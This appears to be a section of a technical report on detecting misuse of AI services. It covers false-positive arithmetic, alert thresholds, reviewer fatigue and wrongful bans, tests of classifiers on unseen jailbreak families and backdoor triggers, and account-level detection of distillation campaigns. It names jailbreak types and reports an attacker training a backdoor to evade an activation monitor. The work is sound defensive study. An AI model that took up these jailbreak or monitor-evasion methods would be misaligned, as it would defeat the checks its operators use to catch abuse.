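At the published flag rate of 0.05%, 10 million exchanges would produce 5,000 flags. If 100 exchanges were harmful and the classifier caught 90, precision would be 1.8%. If 4,000 were harmful and it caught 3,600, precision would be 72% and the false-positive rate would be 0.014%. The flag rate is the same in both cases, and it would also fall if the classifier got worse at catching attacks.

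A refusal rate has the same problem, and it may also include requests that the model declined on its own, without a classifier. An operator can estimate the false-positive rate more accurately by having people read a random sample of flags. When attacks are rare, the false-positive rate is close to the flag rate multiplied by the share of flags that are harmless.

Reading the flagged activity doesn't always show whether an alert was correct. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes a company report on about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in a 30-day period. The people in the report's case studies were working scientists, and Anthropic could not be certain whether they intended harm, so it is unclear whether those flags were true positives.

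Security teams call an alert a benign trigger when a rule correctly matches an event that has a legitimate explanation. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre. About 49% were benign triggers, at least 27% were failed attacks, and 0.01% related to successful ones. A detector's measured performance on such data depends heavily on whether evaluators count failed attacks and benign triggers as true or false positives. When a biology classifier flags a vaccine researcher's question about viral transmission, the alert is a benign trigger, and two companies could easily count it differently.

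### Choosing the threshold

The simplest method is to score a large sample of harmless items and set the threshold at a high percentile, so that, for example, only the top 0.1% exceed it. This requires no attack examples, so it works for both supervised and unsupervised detectors. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated classifiers this way, to a 0.1% refusal rate on the public WildChat conversations. On production traffic, their rebuilt 2025 design and the exchange classifier both had lower refusal rates. The difference favoured customers, but it shows that a threshold set on one collection doesn't produce exactly the same refusal rate on another.

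Confirming a very low false-positive rate requires a very large sample. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.0009%, a builder would need about 333,000 harmless exchanges with no false alarms. The sample must also contain no harmful exchanges. A million unlabelled exchanges from the hypothetical provider would include about ten harmful ones. If those had the ten highest scores, a builder who allowed nine flags per million would set the threshold too high to catch the tenth.

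Some teams instead rank alerts by score and review as many as they have time for, starting from the top. Uetz and colleagues recommend this over a fixed threshold, which usually produces too many alerts or too few. In one of their datasets, 44 of 9,186 alerts were real. The top 10% of the ranked list contained 43 of them, compared with about 29 when alerts were ranked by severity. In another dataset, the top 10% contained 50 of the 51 real alerts, compared with about 8 when ranked by severity. Detection rules had already filtered this data, so real attacks made up 0.5% of the alerts in the first dataset and 3% in the second, far more than in raw API traffic.

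An alert budget keeps the workload steady, but the number of attacks varies. On a quiet day the team reads harmless alerts, and during a large campaign real attacks fall below the cut-off. An attacker can also set off decoy alerts to use up the reviewers' time. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* uses the term "uninvestigated rate" for the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. It helps to track this rate and to read a few alerts from below the cut-off.

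Neither method considers how bad a missed attack would be. Expected cost does:

```
daily cost  =  N × [ C_miss × π × (1 − TPR)  +  C_false × (1 − π) × FPR ]
```

*N* is the number of exchanges a day, *C_miss* is the cost of a missed attack, and *C_false* is the cost of a false alert. Suppose that the hypothetical provider puts these at $100,000 and $20, and can choose between three thresholds:

| Threshold | Attacks caught | False alerts | Precision | Cost of misses | Cost of false alerts | Total |
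|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 50 | 90 | 36% | $5,000,000 | $1,800 | $5.0 million |
| **Medium** | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $1.1 million |
| **Low** | 95 | 100,000 | 0.1% | $500,000 | $2,000,000 | $2.5 million |

The medium threshold costs least, even though 98% of its alerts are false. A lower threshold would catch five more attacks but add 95,000 false alerts, at a cost of $380,000 per additional attack caught. If a missed attack cost only $1,000, the high threshold would be cheapest. So a precision of 1.8% may be sensible for a weapons classifier but unreasonable for a spam filter.

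By the same reasoning, an alert on a single exchange is worth raising when the probability of harm exceeds *C_false* / (*C_false* + *C_miss*), which is 0.02% here. A classifier's raw score usually isn't that probability. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that an exchange in the training data is harmful. When only 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 0.1%.

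The formula's weak point is *C_miss*, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the harm from helping someone make a weapon, and changing the value tenfold can change the answer. The formula also gives every false alert the same weight and assumes that an alert stops the attack. Both assumptions become doubtful when reviewers are overloaded.

### What false alarms do to reviewers

Axelsson assumed that a security officer would tolerate at most one false alarm for every real one. No experiments on intrusion detection existed at the time, so he relied on studies of people who ran power stations, paper mills and ships.

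*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) tested the effect of that figure on volunteers, many of them students. Each participant decided which alerts to escalate. The alerts concerned "impossible travel", such as logins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. One group of 25 people saw 25 real alerts and 25 false ones. The other group of 26 saw 7 real alerts and 43 false ones, or 86% false.

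The group with more false alarms took 40% longer (a median of 18.8 minutes, versus 13.4). The average share of escalated alerts that were real (precision) fell from 80% to 42%. Participants escalated 78% of real alerts in the first group and 69% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The base rate accounts for nearly all of the fall in precision. Someone who escalates 78% of real alerts and 20% of false ones has a precision of about 80% on the first set and 39% on the second, while judging individual alerts equally well in both. Overall accuracy was about 75% in both groups. The slowdown is better evidence of a change in behaviour. Sessions lasted under an hour, so the experiment can't show what months of false alarms do to people. Its highest share of false alarms was also well below the hypothetical provider's 98%. Layman and Roden cite a 2018 phishing experiment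 in which people missed more attacks, but only when 99% of the alarms were false.

Professionals also make mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six cases from their own security centre. The analysts made the right decision 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the cause. If the hypothetical provider's reviewers erred on 17% of all alerts, they would dismiss about 15 of the 90 real attacks and act against 850 harmless exchanges, so precision after human review would be only about 8%. Six cases are too few to take that figure literally, but they suggest that builders should be careful about treating reviewers' decisions as true labels.

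Teams also respond to false alarms by changing the detector. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined nine years of revisions to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exceptions were still in force after three years. Of the exceptions based on a file's location, 64% would let through any ordinary program that used the right file name. An AI provider would make the same mistake if it exempted requests labelled "security testing" in metadata that the caller supplies.

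Having a language model review alerts before analysts do reduces their workload but misses some attacks. In simulations in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model closed about 90% of false-positive alerts, reducing them from 33 a day to about 3. It also closed between a third and a half of the alerts that showed a real attack. The share of attacks that reached analysts fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%.

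Raising the threshold has a similar drawback. Yang and colleagues studied a supercomputing centre whose nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Even at that volume, the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks.

### What wrongly blocked users lose

When a false alert goes only to a reviewer, the customer loses some privacy because a stranger reads the conversation. A wrongly blocked answer delays the customer by a few minutes, or longer if they have to find another tool. A customer whose account is wrongly suspended can lose their saved work, and if the account belongs to a business, its application stops working for all of its customers.

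Published ban figures give a rough idea of the scale. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals in the second half of 2024. No AI Lockout, a campaign for users who have lost their accounts, quotes figures for Anthropic from a six-month period a year later of 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals.

About 0.1% of bans were reversed in both periods, but that isn't the error rate, because most banned users never appealed. If they would have won as often as those who did appeal, about 46,000 of the 2024 bans were mistakes. The real number could be much lower, since a spammer with a thousand accounts has little reason to appeal. It could also be higher if the company rejects valid appeals. According to No AI Lockout, ordinary users get only "a form and silence", which would discourage honest people from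 appealing too.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026. If 0.1% of them were mistaken, 11,400 accounts would have been wrongly banned in six months. The total includes bans for using Claude from unsupported regions, and it doesn't show how many bans began with a misuse detector.

The harm a false alert does depends on the response, so one detector can have several thresholds. The operator can send an exchange to a reviewer at a low score, switch the customer to a weaker model at a higher one, and suspend an account only on strong evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* warns that when hackers are rare, acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise.

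### Why unsupervised detectors raise more false alarms

An unsupervised detector flags unusual activity, and a large service has many unusual customers who mean no harm. Suppose that 0.1% of the hypothetical provider's exchanges are harmless but unusual enough to score as high as the attacks. There would then be 10,000 of these exchanges and only 100 harmful ones, so any threshold low enough to catch the attacks would have a precision of about 1%. A better estimate of what is normal won't help, because the harmless exchanges are in fact unusual. Labeled examples can help if the two groups differ in some way other than how unusual they are.

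A small amount of older evidence supports the same conclusion. All the anomaly-detection results Axelsson could find had false-positive rates at least ten times the limit in his scenario, while the best signature-based system came close to meeting that limit. But the anomaly-detection results came from one study of two tools, and some signature-based systems also did badly. Methods that looked for abnormal behaviour in individual programs also came close to the limit, probably because a single program's normal behaviour varies so little.

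Broad rules have a similar problem. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that network rules that match a general characteristic of attacks create significantly more unnecessary work for analysts than specific rules do. In tests by Uetz and colleagues, ranking alerts by rarity gave an average AUROC of 0.48, no better than chance. Results ranged from 0.99 on one dataset to 0.02 on another, where 98% of the alerts were real, so attacks could hardly be rare. Ranking by rarity works when attacks are rare and normal activity is repetitive, but a builder can't assume that normal use of a general-purpose model is repetitive.

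A supervised classifier loses its advantage when an attack doesn't resemble its training examples. Precision depends on the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. Suppose a classifier catches 1% of a new kind of attack and flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, a ratio of 20. An anomaly detector that catches 50% and flags 1% has a ratio of 50, so its alerts are more likely to be real, although it raises 20 times as many false ones. Axelsson noted that the signature systems' detection rates fell sharply on unknown attacks without a matching rise in false alarms, so their operators would have seen no sign of the problem.

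Labels also help little when harmful and harmless requests look the same. A classifier can learn to recognise questions about adapting bird flu to mammals, but if the text doesn't reveal the purpose, the classifier will flag a vaccine researcher as readily as an attacker. An anomaly detector that examines account behaviour might separate the two if they behave differently.

The comparison also depends on how many decisions each detector makes. Ten million exchanges a day form about 6,700 windows of 1,500, so the 0.3% false-positive rate that Liu and colleagues measured would produce about 20 false alerts a day, compared with 5,000 from the classifier. However, an analyst would have 1,500 requests to search for each of those 20 alerts.

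## Testing detectors on known and unseen attacks

Experiments support the common belief that supervised classifiers are better than unsupervised detectors at catching known threats. There is weaker support for the belief that unsupervised detectors are better at catching new ones. Training on labeled data often helps a classifier catch attacks it has never seen, although some new attacks evade it completely.

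### How cross-validation flatters a classifier

Developers usually test a classifier by cross-validation. They shuffle the labelled data, divide it into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been used for testing. Many papers summarise the result as AUROC (also written AUC), where 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing.

Shuffling puts items from the same source into both training and testing. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this matters on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The prompts cover jailbreaks, prompt injections, plain harmful requests and harmless text such as office emails. Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of four language models and compared cross-validation with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains a probe on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats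 this for each dataset.

For the model Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 with datasets left out. Across the four models, cross-validation overstated AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. The official test splits that come with some datasets were just as misleading, because they share a source with the training data:

| Dataset | Correct on the official test split | Correct with the whole dataset left out |
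|---|---|---|
| **Mosscap (attempts to extract a password)** | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| **Jayavibhav (attacks and harmless prompts)** | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| **Enron (harmless emails)** | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| **SafeGuard (attacks and harmless prompts)** | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Every error on the Enron emails is a false alarm, so the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% on them. If a new customer's traffic resembled those emails, an operator who relied on the 0.8% figure would get more than twenty times the expected number of alerts.

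One likely reason is that most of the datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A probe could get the right answer by recognising where a prompt came from, and a separate classifier named the source correctly 96.6% of the time. To look for such shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of them zero and many of them interpretable. Each feature gets a retention score:

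```
retention of feature j  =  smallest value, over every left-out dataset i, of

        (weight of j when dataset i is left out) / (weight of j with all datasets)
```

Suppose a feature that responds to email formatting has a weight of −2.0 with all the data and −0.3 without the Enron emails. Its retention is at most 0.15, so most of its weight came from one dataset. With a retention cut-off of 0.5, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. On Llama, the share rose from 14% to 56% as the cut-off rose from 0.3 to 0.7.

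Fomin doesn't claim that these features cause the gap. Removing all the shortcuts on Llama changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, did not close the gap either. Pooling may account for part of the gap, because the leave-one-dataset-out AUROC combines scores from 17 separately trained probes that may not share a scale. The drops in the table are not affected by pooling.

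### New types of attack from a familiar source

Leaving out a dataset tests a classifier on a new source, even if the kind of attack is familiar. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, did roughly the reverse. They took 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts from two earlier collections and fine-tuned BERT, a small language model that researchers often use for classification. With random splits, it caught 98.3% of jailbreaks. The team then left out one type of jailbreak at a time:

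| Type left out of training | What the prompt does | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| **Character role play** | Asks the model to play a character | 96% |
| **Superior model** | Tells the model to act as a more powerful one | 100% |
| **Sudo mode** | Invokes an administrator mode without restrictions | 100% |
| **Simulated jailbreaking** | Asks the model to act as if someone had already jailbroken it | 96% |
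| **Ethical appeal** | Argues that breaking the rules is morally right | 92% |

Overall accuracy was at least 99% in every test, so false alarms must have been rare. The results show that a classifier can recognise attacks it was not trained on, and they look much better than those of the industrial-network detectors that failed on left-out attacks.

However, the left-out types weren't very different from the training data. Superior model, sudo mode and simulated jailbreaking all claim special privileges, so when one was left out, the other two remained in training. The classifier did worst on ethical appeal, which had no similar type in training. Other classifiers, with accuracy a little above 80%, had assigned types to unlabeled jailbreaks, so some examples of a left-out type probably stayed in the training data under the wrong label. The training and test prompts also came from the same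 collections, so the classifier could still learn any style they shared.

In Fomin's tests, detection was much less reliable when the source changed too. With one dataset left out at a time, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests without jailbreaks. Detection also depended on the underlying model. Probes caught 98.9% of the prompt injections in the InjecAgent dataset when they read Llama's activations, but none when they read those of the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B.

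Fomin also left whole categories of datasets out of training. With both AdvBench and HarmBench left out, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on one had improved the probe's accuracy on the other. Leaving out two jailbreak datasets lowered accuracy on them only from 70.8% to 69.8%. A builder therefore can't assume that training on labelled jailbreaks from one collection will help detect jailbreaks from another.

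### Labels and no labels on the same attacks

None of these tests included an unsupervised detector. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) compared supervised and unsupervised detectors on backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

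Their unsupervised method looks at how the model's activations change from layer to layer as it finishes reading the prompt:

```
δ_l  =  h_(l+1) − h_l                      change between two neighbouring layers
s_l  =  ‖ (δ_l − μ_l) / σ_l ‖              how unusual that change is
D    =  √( (z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄) )            combined anomaly score
```

Here *h_l* is the list of activations at layer *l*, and *μ_l* and *σ_l* are the average and spread of the changes, estimated from 200 harmless prompts. The list *z* holds the standardised values of *s_l*, one per layer, and *z̄* is their average over the harmless prompts. The matrix *P* accounts for layers that normally vary together, so the score doesn't count the same anomaly several times. A high *D* means the prompt's activations changed across the layers in an unusual way.

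The team tested 14 backdoored versions of Llama-3-8B, covering seven kinds of trigger and two hidden behaviours. They also trained supervised classifiers on the layer scores, using labelled examples of every attack except the one being tested. The best of these missed an average of 5.6% of triggered prompts, compared with 9.4% for the unsupervised method, so labels appeared to help even with attacks left out of training.

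The comparison is weaker than it looks. The unsupervised average includes one damaged model that showed the backdoor's behaviour even without the trigger. The unsupervised method missed 77% of triggered prompts on that model, and its average miss rate falls to 4.2% without it. If the supervised average also covers all 14 models, the classifier could have matched the unsupervised method on the other 13, missed about 24% on the damaged one, and still averaged 5.6%. The unsupervised method also flagged about 12% of harmless prompts. No false-positive rate is reported for the classifier, so it may have missed fewer attacks only because it raised more false alarms.

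Min and colleagues argue that a real defender would not have such labels anyway. In their scenario, an outsider tampers with a model before the operator gets it, and only the outsider knows the trigger, so the operator can't collect triggered prompts. This argument is convincing for a model downloaded from a stranger, but a company that trained its own model could plant several triggers in a copy and label the results, much as the researchers did.

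On known attacks the advantage of labels is clearer. The same team compared its method with LLMScan, a supervised detector that trains separately for each model and type of attack. These are the AUROCs on the smallest and largest gaps between models:

| Attack | Llama-3-8B, no labels | Llama-3-8B, labels | Qwen2.5-14B, no labels | Qwen2.5-14B, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Do anything now" template** | 0.927 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
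| **Gibberish added to the request** | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| **Soft role play** | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| **Harmful request in plain words** | 0.647 | 0.986 | 0.937 | 0.981 |

Labels made the most difference for plainly worded harmful requests, which have no odd template or characters to identify them. That difference was much smaller on the larger model. LLMScan has to run the model 65 to 113 times to check one prompt, while the unsupervised method uses the single pass the model makes anyway.

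### A strange-looking attack and eleven others

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of detectors on new attacks because they hold the false alarm rate low. They trained a linear probe on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts, then tested it on twelve families of jailbreak that were not in its training data. They compared it with other detectors, including windowed perplexity, which needs no attack labels. Windowed perplexity measures how improbable each stretch of a prompt is under a language model, so random characters score much higher than an ordinary sentence.

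The researchers set each threshold to flag about 1% of harmless prompts from real users. One of the attack families, SAA, adds an odd string of characters to a harmful request:

| Model | Probe, average of 12 families | Perplexity, average of 12 families | Probe, SAA only | Perplexity, SAA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2** | 36% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| **Llama-3** | 42% | 16% | 0% | 100% |
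| **Mistral** | 29% | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| **Vicuna** | 19% | 9% | 0% | 25% |

The supervised probe caught about twice as many unseen attacks as perplexity on average. But it caught no SAA attacks on any model, while perplexity caught all of them on three models. SAA accounts for much of perplexity's average. Without SAA, perplexity caught only 4% to 10% of the attacks, since most of the others use fluent language.

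So an unsupervised detector can work very well against a new attack if the attack is unusual in the way the detector measures. Neither detector did well overall, and even at its best the probe missed more than half of the attacks. The autoencoder that Liang and colleagues tested on unseen jailbreaks doesn't settle the question either, because its input came from supervised probes.

### How few labels are enough

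An older paper, *ADBench* (2022), suggests that a few labels can help a lot. It compared 30 algorithms on 57 datasets, from medical records to card fraud. Fourteen were unsupervised, nine were fully supervised and seven were semi-supervised, which here means they learned from a few labelled anomalies and the remaining unlabelled data.

Most semi-supervised methods needed labels for only 1% of the anomalies in the training data to beat the best unsupervised method, while most fully supervised methods needed 10%. If the training data contained 1,000 attacks, that would mean 10 labels or 100. With 1% labelled, the typical AUROC was 0.76 for semi-supervised methods and 0.61 for supervised ones, so a builder with very few labels should also use the unlabelled traffic.

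Those numbers measure how well detectors find known threats, though. The benchmark trained on a random 70% of each dataset and tested on the rest, so the labelled anomalies were of the same kinds as the test anomalies. An operator's first ten labels would be less representative, because they would come from attacks that someone had already found.

In a separate experiment on the benchmark, artificial anomalies of four kinds replaced the real ones. Labels gave a clear advantage only when the anomalies formed a cluster. When anomalies were scattered far from normal data, stood out only from their neighbours, or combined ordinary values in odd ways, most methods that used labels did worse than the best unsupervised method for that kind. A few labelled examples represent a cluster well but reveal little about anomalies that all differ from each other. By this logic, labelling a few of fifty accounts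 that share a template should be enough to find the others, whereas labelling a few one-off intrusions would help less in finding the next one.

### New topics, new intentions and new customers

The benchmark's datasets were mostly tables of numbers, but *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) tested ten unsupervised detectors on text embeddings from various language models. Detection was good when the anomalies differed from normal text in topic. For encyclopedia entries, the best embeddings gave an average AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 across the detectors. When positive film reviews were normal and negative ones were the anomalies, the best average was 0.56, barely above guessing.

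Harmful requests can resemble either case. A question about nerve agents stands out at a company that uses a model to answer billing queries. At a chemistry company, a poisoner's question may differ from a colleague's only in its purpose, which makes it closer to the film reviews.

The choice of embedding mattered more than the choice of detector. On spam text messages, the average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.91 depending on the embedding, and deep-learning detectors did no better than simple ones such as distance to the nearest neighbours. A builder should therefore compare several embeddings before trying a more complicated detector.

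Detectors can also mistake new kinds of harmless activity for attacks. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) describes a test of JailDAM, an autoencoder trained on ordinary questions about images. Its AUROC was 0.91 when the harmless test items came from the same dataset as its training data. Adding harmless medical questions and text-only instructions to the test lowered it to 0.71. The average anomaly score was 0.099 for familiar harmless items, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions, so ordinary questions from a new hospital customer could look slightly more suspicious than an attack.

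### How to set up a sound test

A builder can avoid most of these problems by deciding carefully what to leave out of training. Suppose that one abusive account sends 5,000 requests built on a single template. A random split puts thousands of them in the training data and the rest in the test, where the classifier only has to recognise the template. Three separate splits deal with this:

| What to leave out | What it reveals |
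|---|---|
| **A whole family of attacks** | Whether the detector recognises a method it has not seen |
| **All activity from some customers** | Whether it has learned individual customers' habits or templates |
| **Everything after a certain date** | Whether it works on later traffic, including new products and new attacks |

The strictest test uses attacks from an unseen family, sent by unseen customers after the training period. The builder should also test known attack families from unseen customers, because only the difference between the two results shows how much detection drops when the attack is new. Near-identical items need to stay together in either the training data or the test data. Harmless items need the same separation, so the test should include customers whose ordinary work is unlike anything in the training data.

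The test set should include some harmless items that look like attacks. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) applied jailbreak techniques to 620 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. A detector that flags a gardening question because it is written in code has learned to recognise the jailbreak technique rather than harmful content.

Next, the builder sets the threshold to give a fixed, low false-positive rate on one sample of harmless traffic, then measures the true-positive rate on separate test data. The harmless sample has to resemble real traffic. When Tehabsim and colleagues set their probe's threshold on curated prompts, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%, the probe caught 95% of attacks on Llama-2, but its false-positive rate on real users' prompts was about 20%. Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts lowered the false-positive rate to 4% but also reduced detection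 to 71%.

AUROC hides this kind of problem because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator could use. In the same study, a detector called MTK had an AUROC of 0.94 for SAA attacks on Llama-2 but caught only 11% of them at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. At 7.6%, it caught all of them. The harmless test set had 500 prompts, so the higher rate meant 11 more false alarms. The true-positive rate for each attack family at a stated false-positive rate is far more useful than one average.

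### How sure the numbers are

Suppose that a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless items. Its true false-positive rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p* and the items are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − *p*)^3000. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)^3000  =  0.05
p  =  1 − 0.05^(1/3000)  ≈  0.001  =  0.1%
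```

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of items, which gives 0.1% for 3,000 items. At that rate, the hypothetical provider with 10 million exchanges a day would still face 10,000 false alerts a day, so finding no false alerts in 3,000 items offers limited reassurance.

The items also have to be independent. If the 3,000 came from 30 customers, and the detector flags either all or none of each customer's requests, the test has in effect checked only 30 items, and the upper limit is about 10%. Sampling from many customers is more informative than taking more requests from the same few.

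True-positive rates need the same care. Min and colleagues' method flagged 46 of 50 "do anything now" prompts on Llama-3, a rate of 92% with a 95% interval of about 81% to 97%. That interval applies only to further prompts of the same kind. Tehabsim and colleagues note that their own intervals don't measure how well a detector would do on a new strategy. If a detector caught all of twelve left-out families, and future families were a random draw from the same pool, it could still miss up to 22% of future families. Attackers choose their methods to avoid detection, so the real miss rate may be higher.

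Random choices in training add more uncertainty. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with 50 different random seeds, which changed its reference examples, among other things. On Mistral, the share of SAA attacks it caught ranged from none to all, while its overall AUROC stayed fairly stable. On every model, the seed that came with the released software ranked first or second by average AUROC. The paper doesn't suggest a reason. A buyer should ask for results from several runs.

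Even a careful test on left-out attacks uses attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. Min and colleagues also tested their method against an attacker who knew it and trained a backdoor to produce a low anomaly score. When this training pushed hardest for a low score, the share of triggered prompts that evaded detection rose from 0% to 76.5% for one kind of trigger, but only to 4% for another. Detectors therefore still need red-teaming after they pass every other test.

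### Which kinds of "new" each detector can catch

The rule of thumb fails because it treats all new attacks alike. The experiments suggest a more specific set of expectations:

| What is new | Supervised classifier | Unsupervised detector |
|---|---|---|
| **A variation on a familiar attack** | Usually catches it | Catches it only if it looks unusual |
| **A familiar harm from an unfamiliar source** | Unpredictable, so it needs testing | Depends on how much the source differs from normal traffic |
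| **A method that leaves odd text or behaviour** | May miss it completely | Often catches it, if it measures the right thing |
| **A fluent attack on a familiar topic** | Catches some | Catches few |
| **A harmful purpose behind ordinary requests** | Misses it | Misses single requests but may notice unusual volume or patterns |
| **A new but harmless use** | Flags it if it resembles a known harm | Often flags it |

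A new attack also becomes a known one once someone labels examples of it, but adding those examples to a detector can weaken its detection of other attacks. MTK compares each prompt with a reference set of harmless and malicious prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 800 malicious examples with ones resembling SAA, then reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of SAA from 44% to 32% and of the other families from 47% to 10%. A builder who adds examples of the latest attack should retest the detector on all the earlier ones before deploying the new version.

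## Detecting model copying across many accounts

Most of those tests scored prompts one at a time, which does little to detect distillation attacks made up of ordinary questions. When Liu and colleagues used DATE, a detector of unusual text, to rank individual copying requests against harmless ones, its AUROC was 0.495, which is no better than guessing. The evidence of copying is in how many similar requests arrive, when they arrive, and which accounts send them.

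### Campaigns spread over thousands of accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted to copy | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
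| **DeepSeek** | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and uncontroversial replies to political questions | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods |
| **Moonshot** | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| **MiniMax** | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

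Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access through networks of false accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

Anthropic gives an example of the kind of prompt it saw, in which the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might write such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

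Some requests were more revealing, such as DeepSeek's prompts asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces training data for a reasoning model. Anthropic has built a detector for such requests, so classifying requests individually can catch part of a campaign.

A large copying campaign may send only a few requests from each account. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt in July 2026 to extract its models' protected reasoning, the record of intermediate steps that the company hides from users. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests with the same extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users, or about four per user, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI then found related prompts across a cluster of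 more than 15,000 users. An isolation forest that scored each account's daily activity would have had almost no evidence to use.

Even the variety of the requests can look normal. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* cites an Anthropic report that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day. Real customers had written the requests, so they were probably as varied as those sent to any other chat service.

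The figures come from companies accusing their competitors, and outsiders can't check them. In July, Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation. TechInformed's *anthropic accuses chinese ai labs of claude distillation* quotes Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, who noted that Anthropic's February disclosure coincided with a debate over chip exports to China. But OpenAI separately linked the core of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot. That makes it more credible that coordinated campaigns exist, though it doesn't show how much the copied data improved anyone's model. In a 2026 Lawfare commentary, Bahrad Sokhansanj argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before restricting AI models further.

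### The government's list of warning signs

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. Their September advisory recommends that AI companies monitor prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour for anomalies. It names three indicators in particular:

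- usage that is high for the price of the subscription
- a new account that immediately uses as much as it can
- throughput on the scale of a large enterprise

These indicators fit the agencies' description, which includes Chinese companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. But all three also fit some honest customers. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that people were running AI agents on $20-a-month Claude subscriptions, sometimes around the clock, and using far more tokens than a typical chat user. A customer who set up such an agent on the day they signed up could trigger the first two indicators. The users in OpenAI's July cluster, who made four requests each, might trigger none of them.

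The agencies also advise companies to compare evidence with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. Campaigns send requests through several routes and switch automatically when a provider blocks one, so each provider may see only a fraction of the activity.

People often object that distillation is a standard technique. The agencies themselves call it legitimate and useful, and Anthropic notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. A builder can't tell from the text of a request whether the customer has permission to train on the answer, because a company distilling its own model and a rival copying it could send identical prompts.

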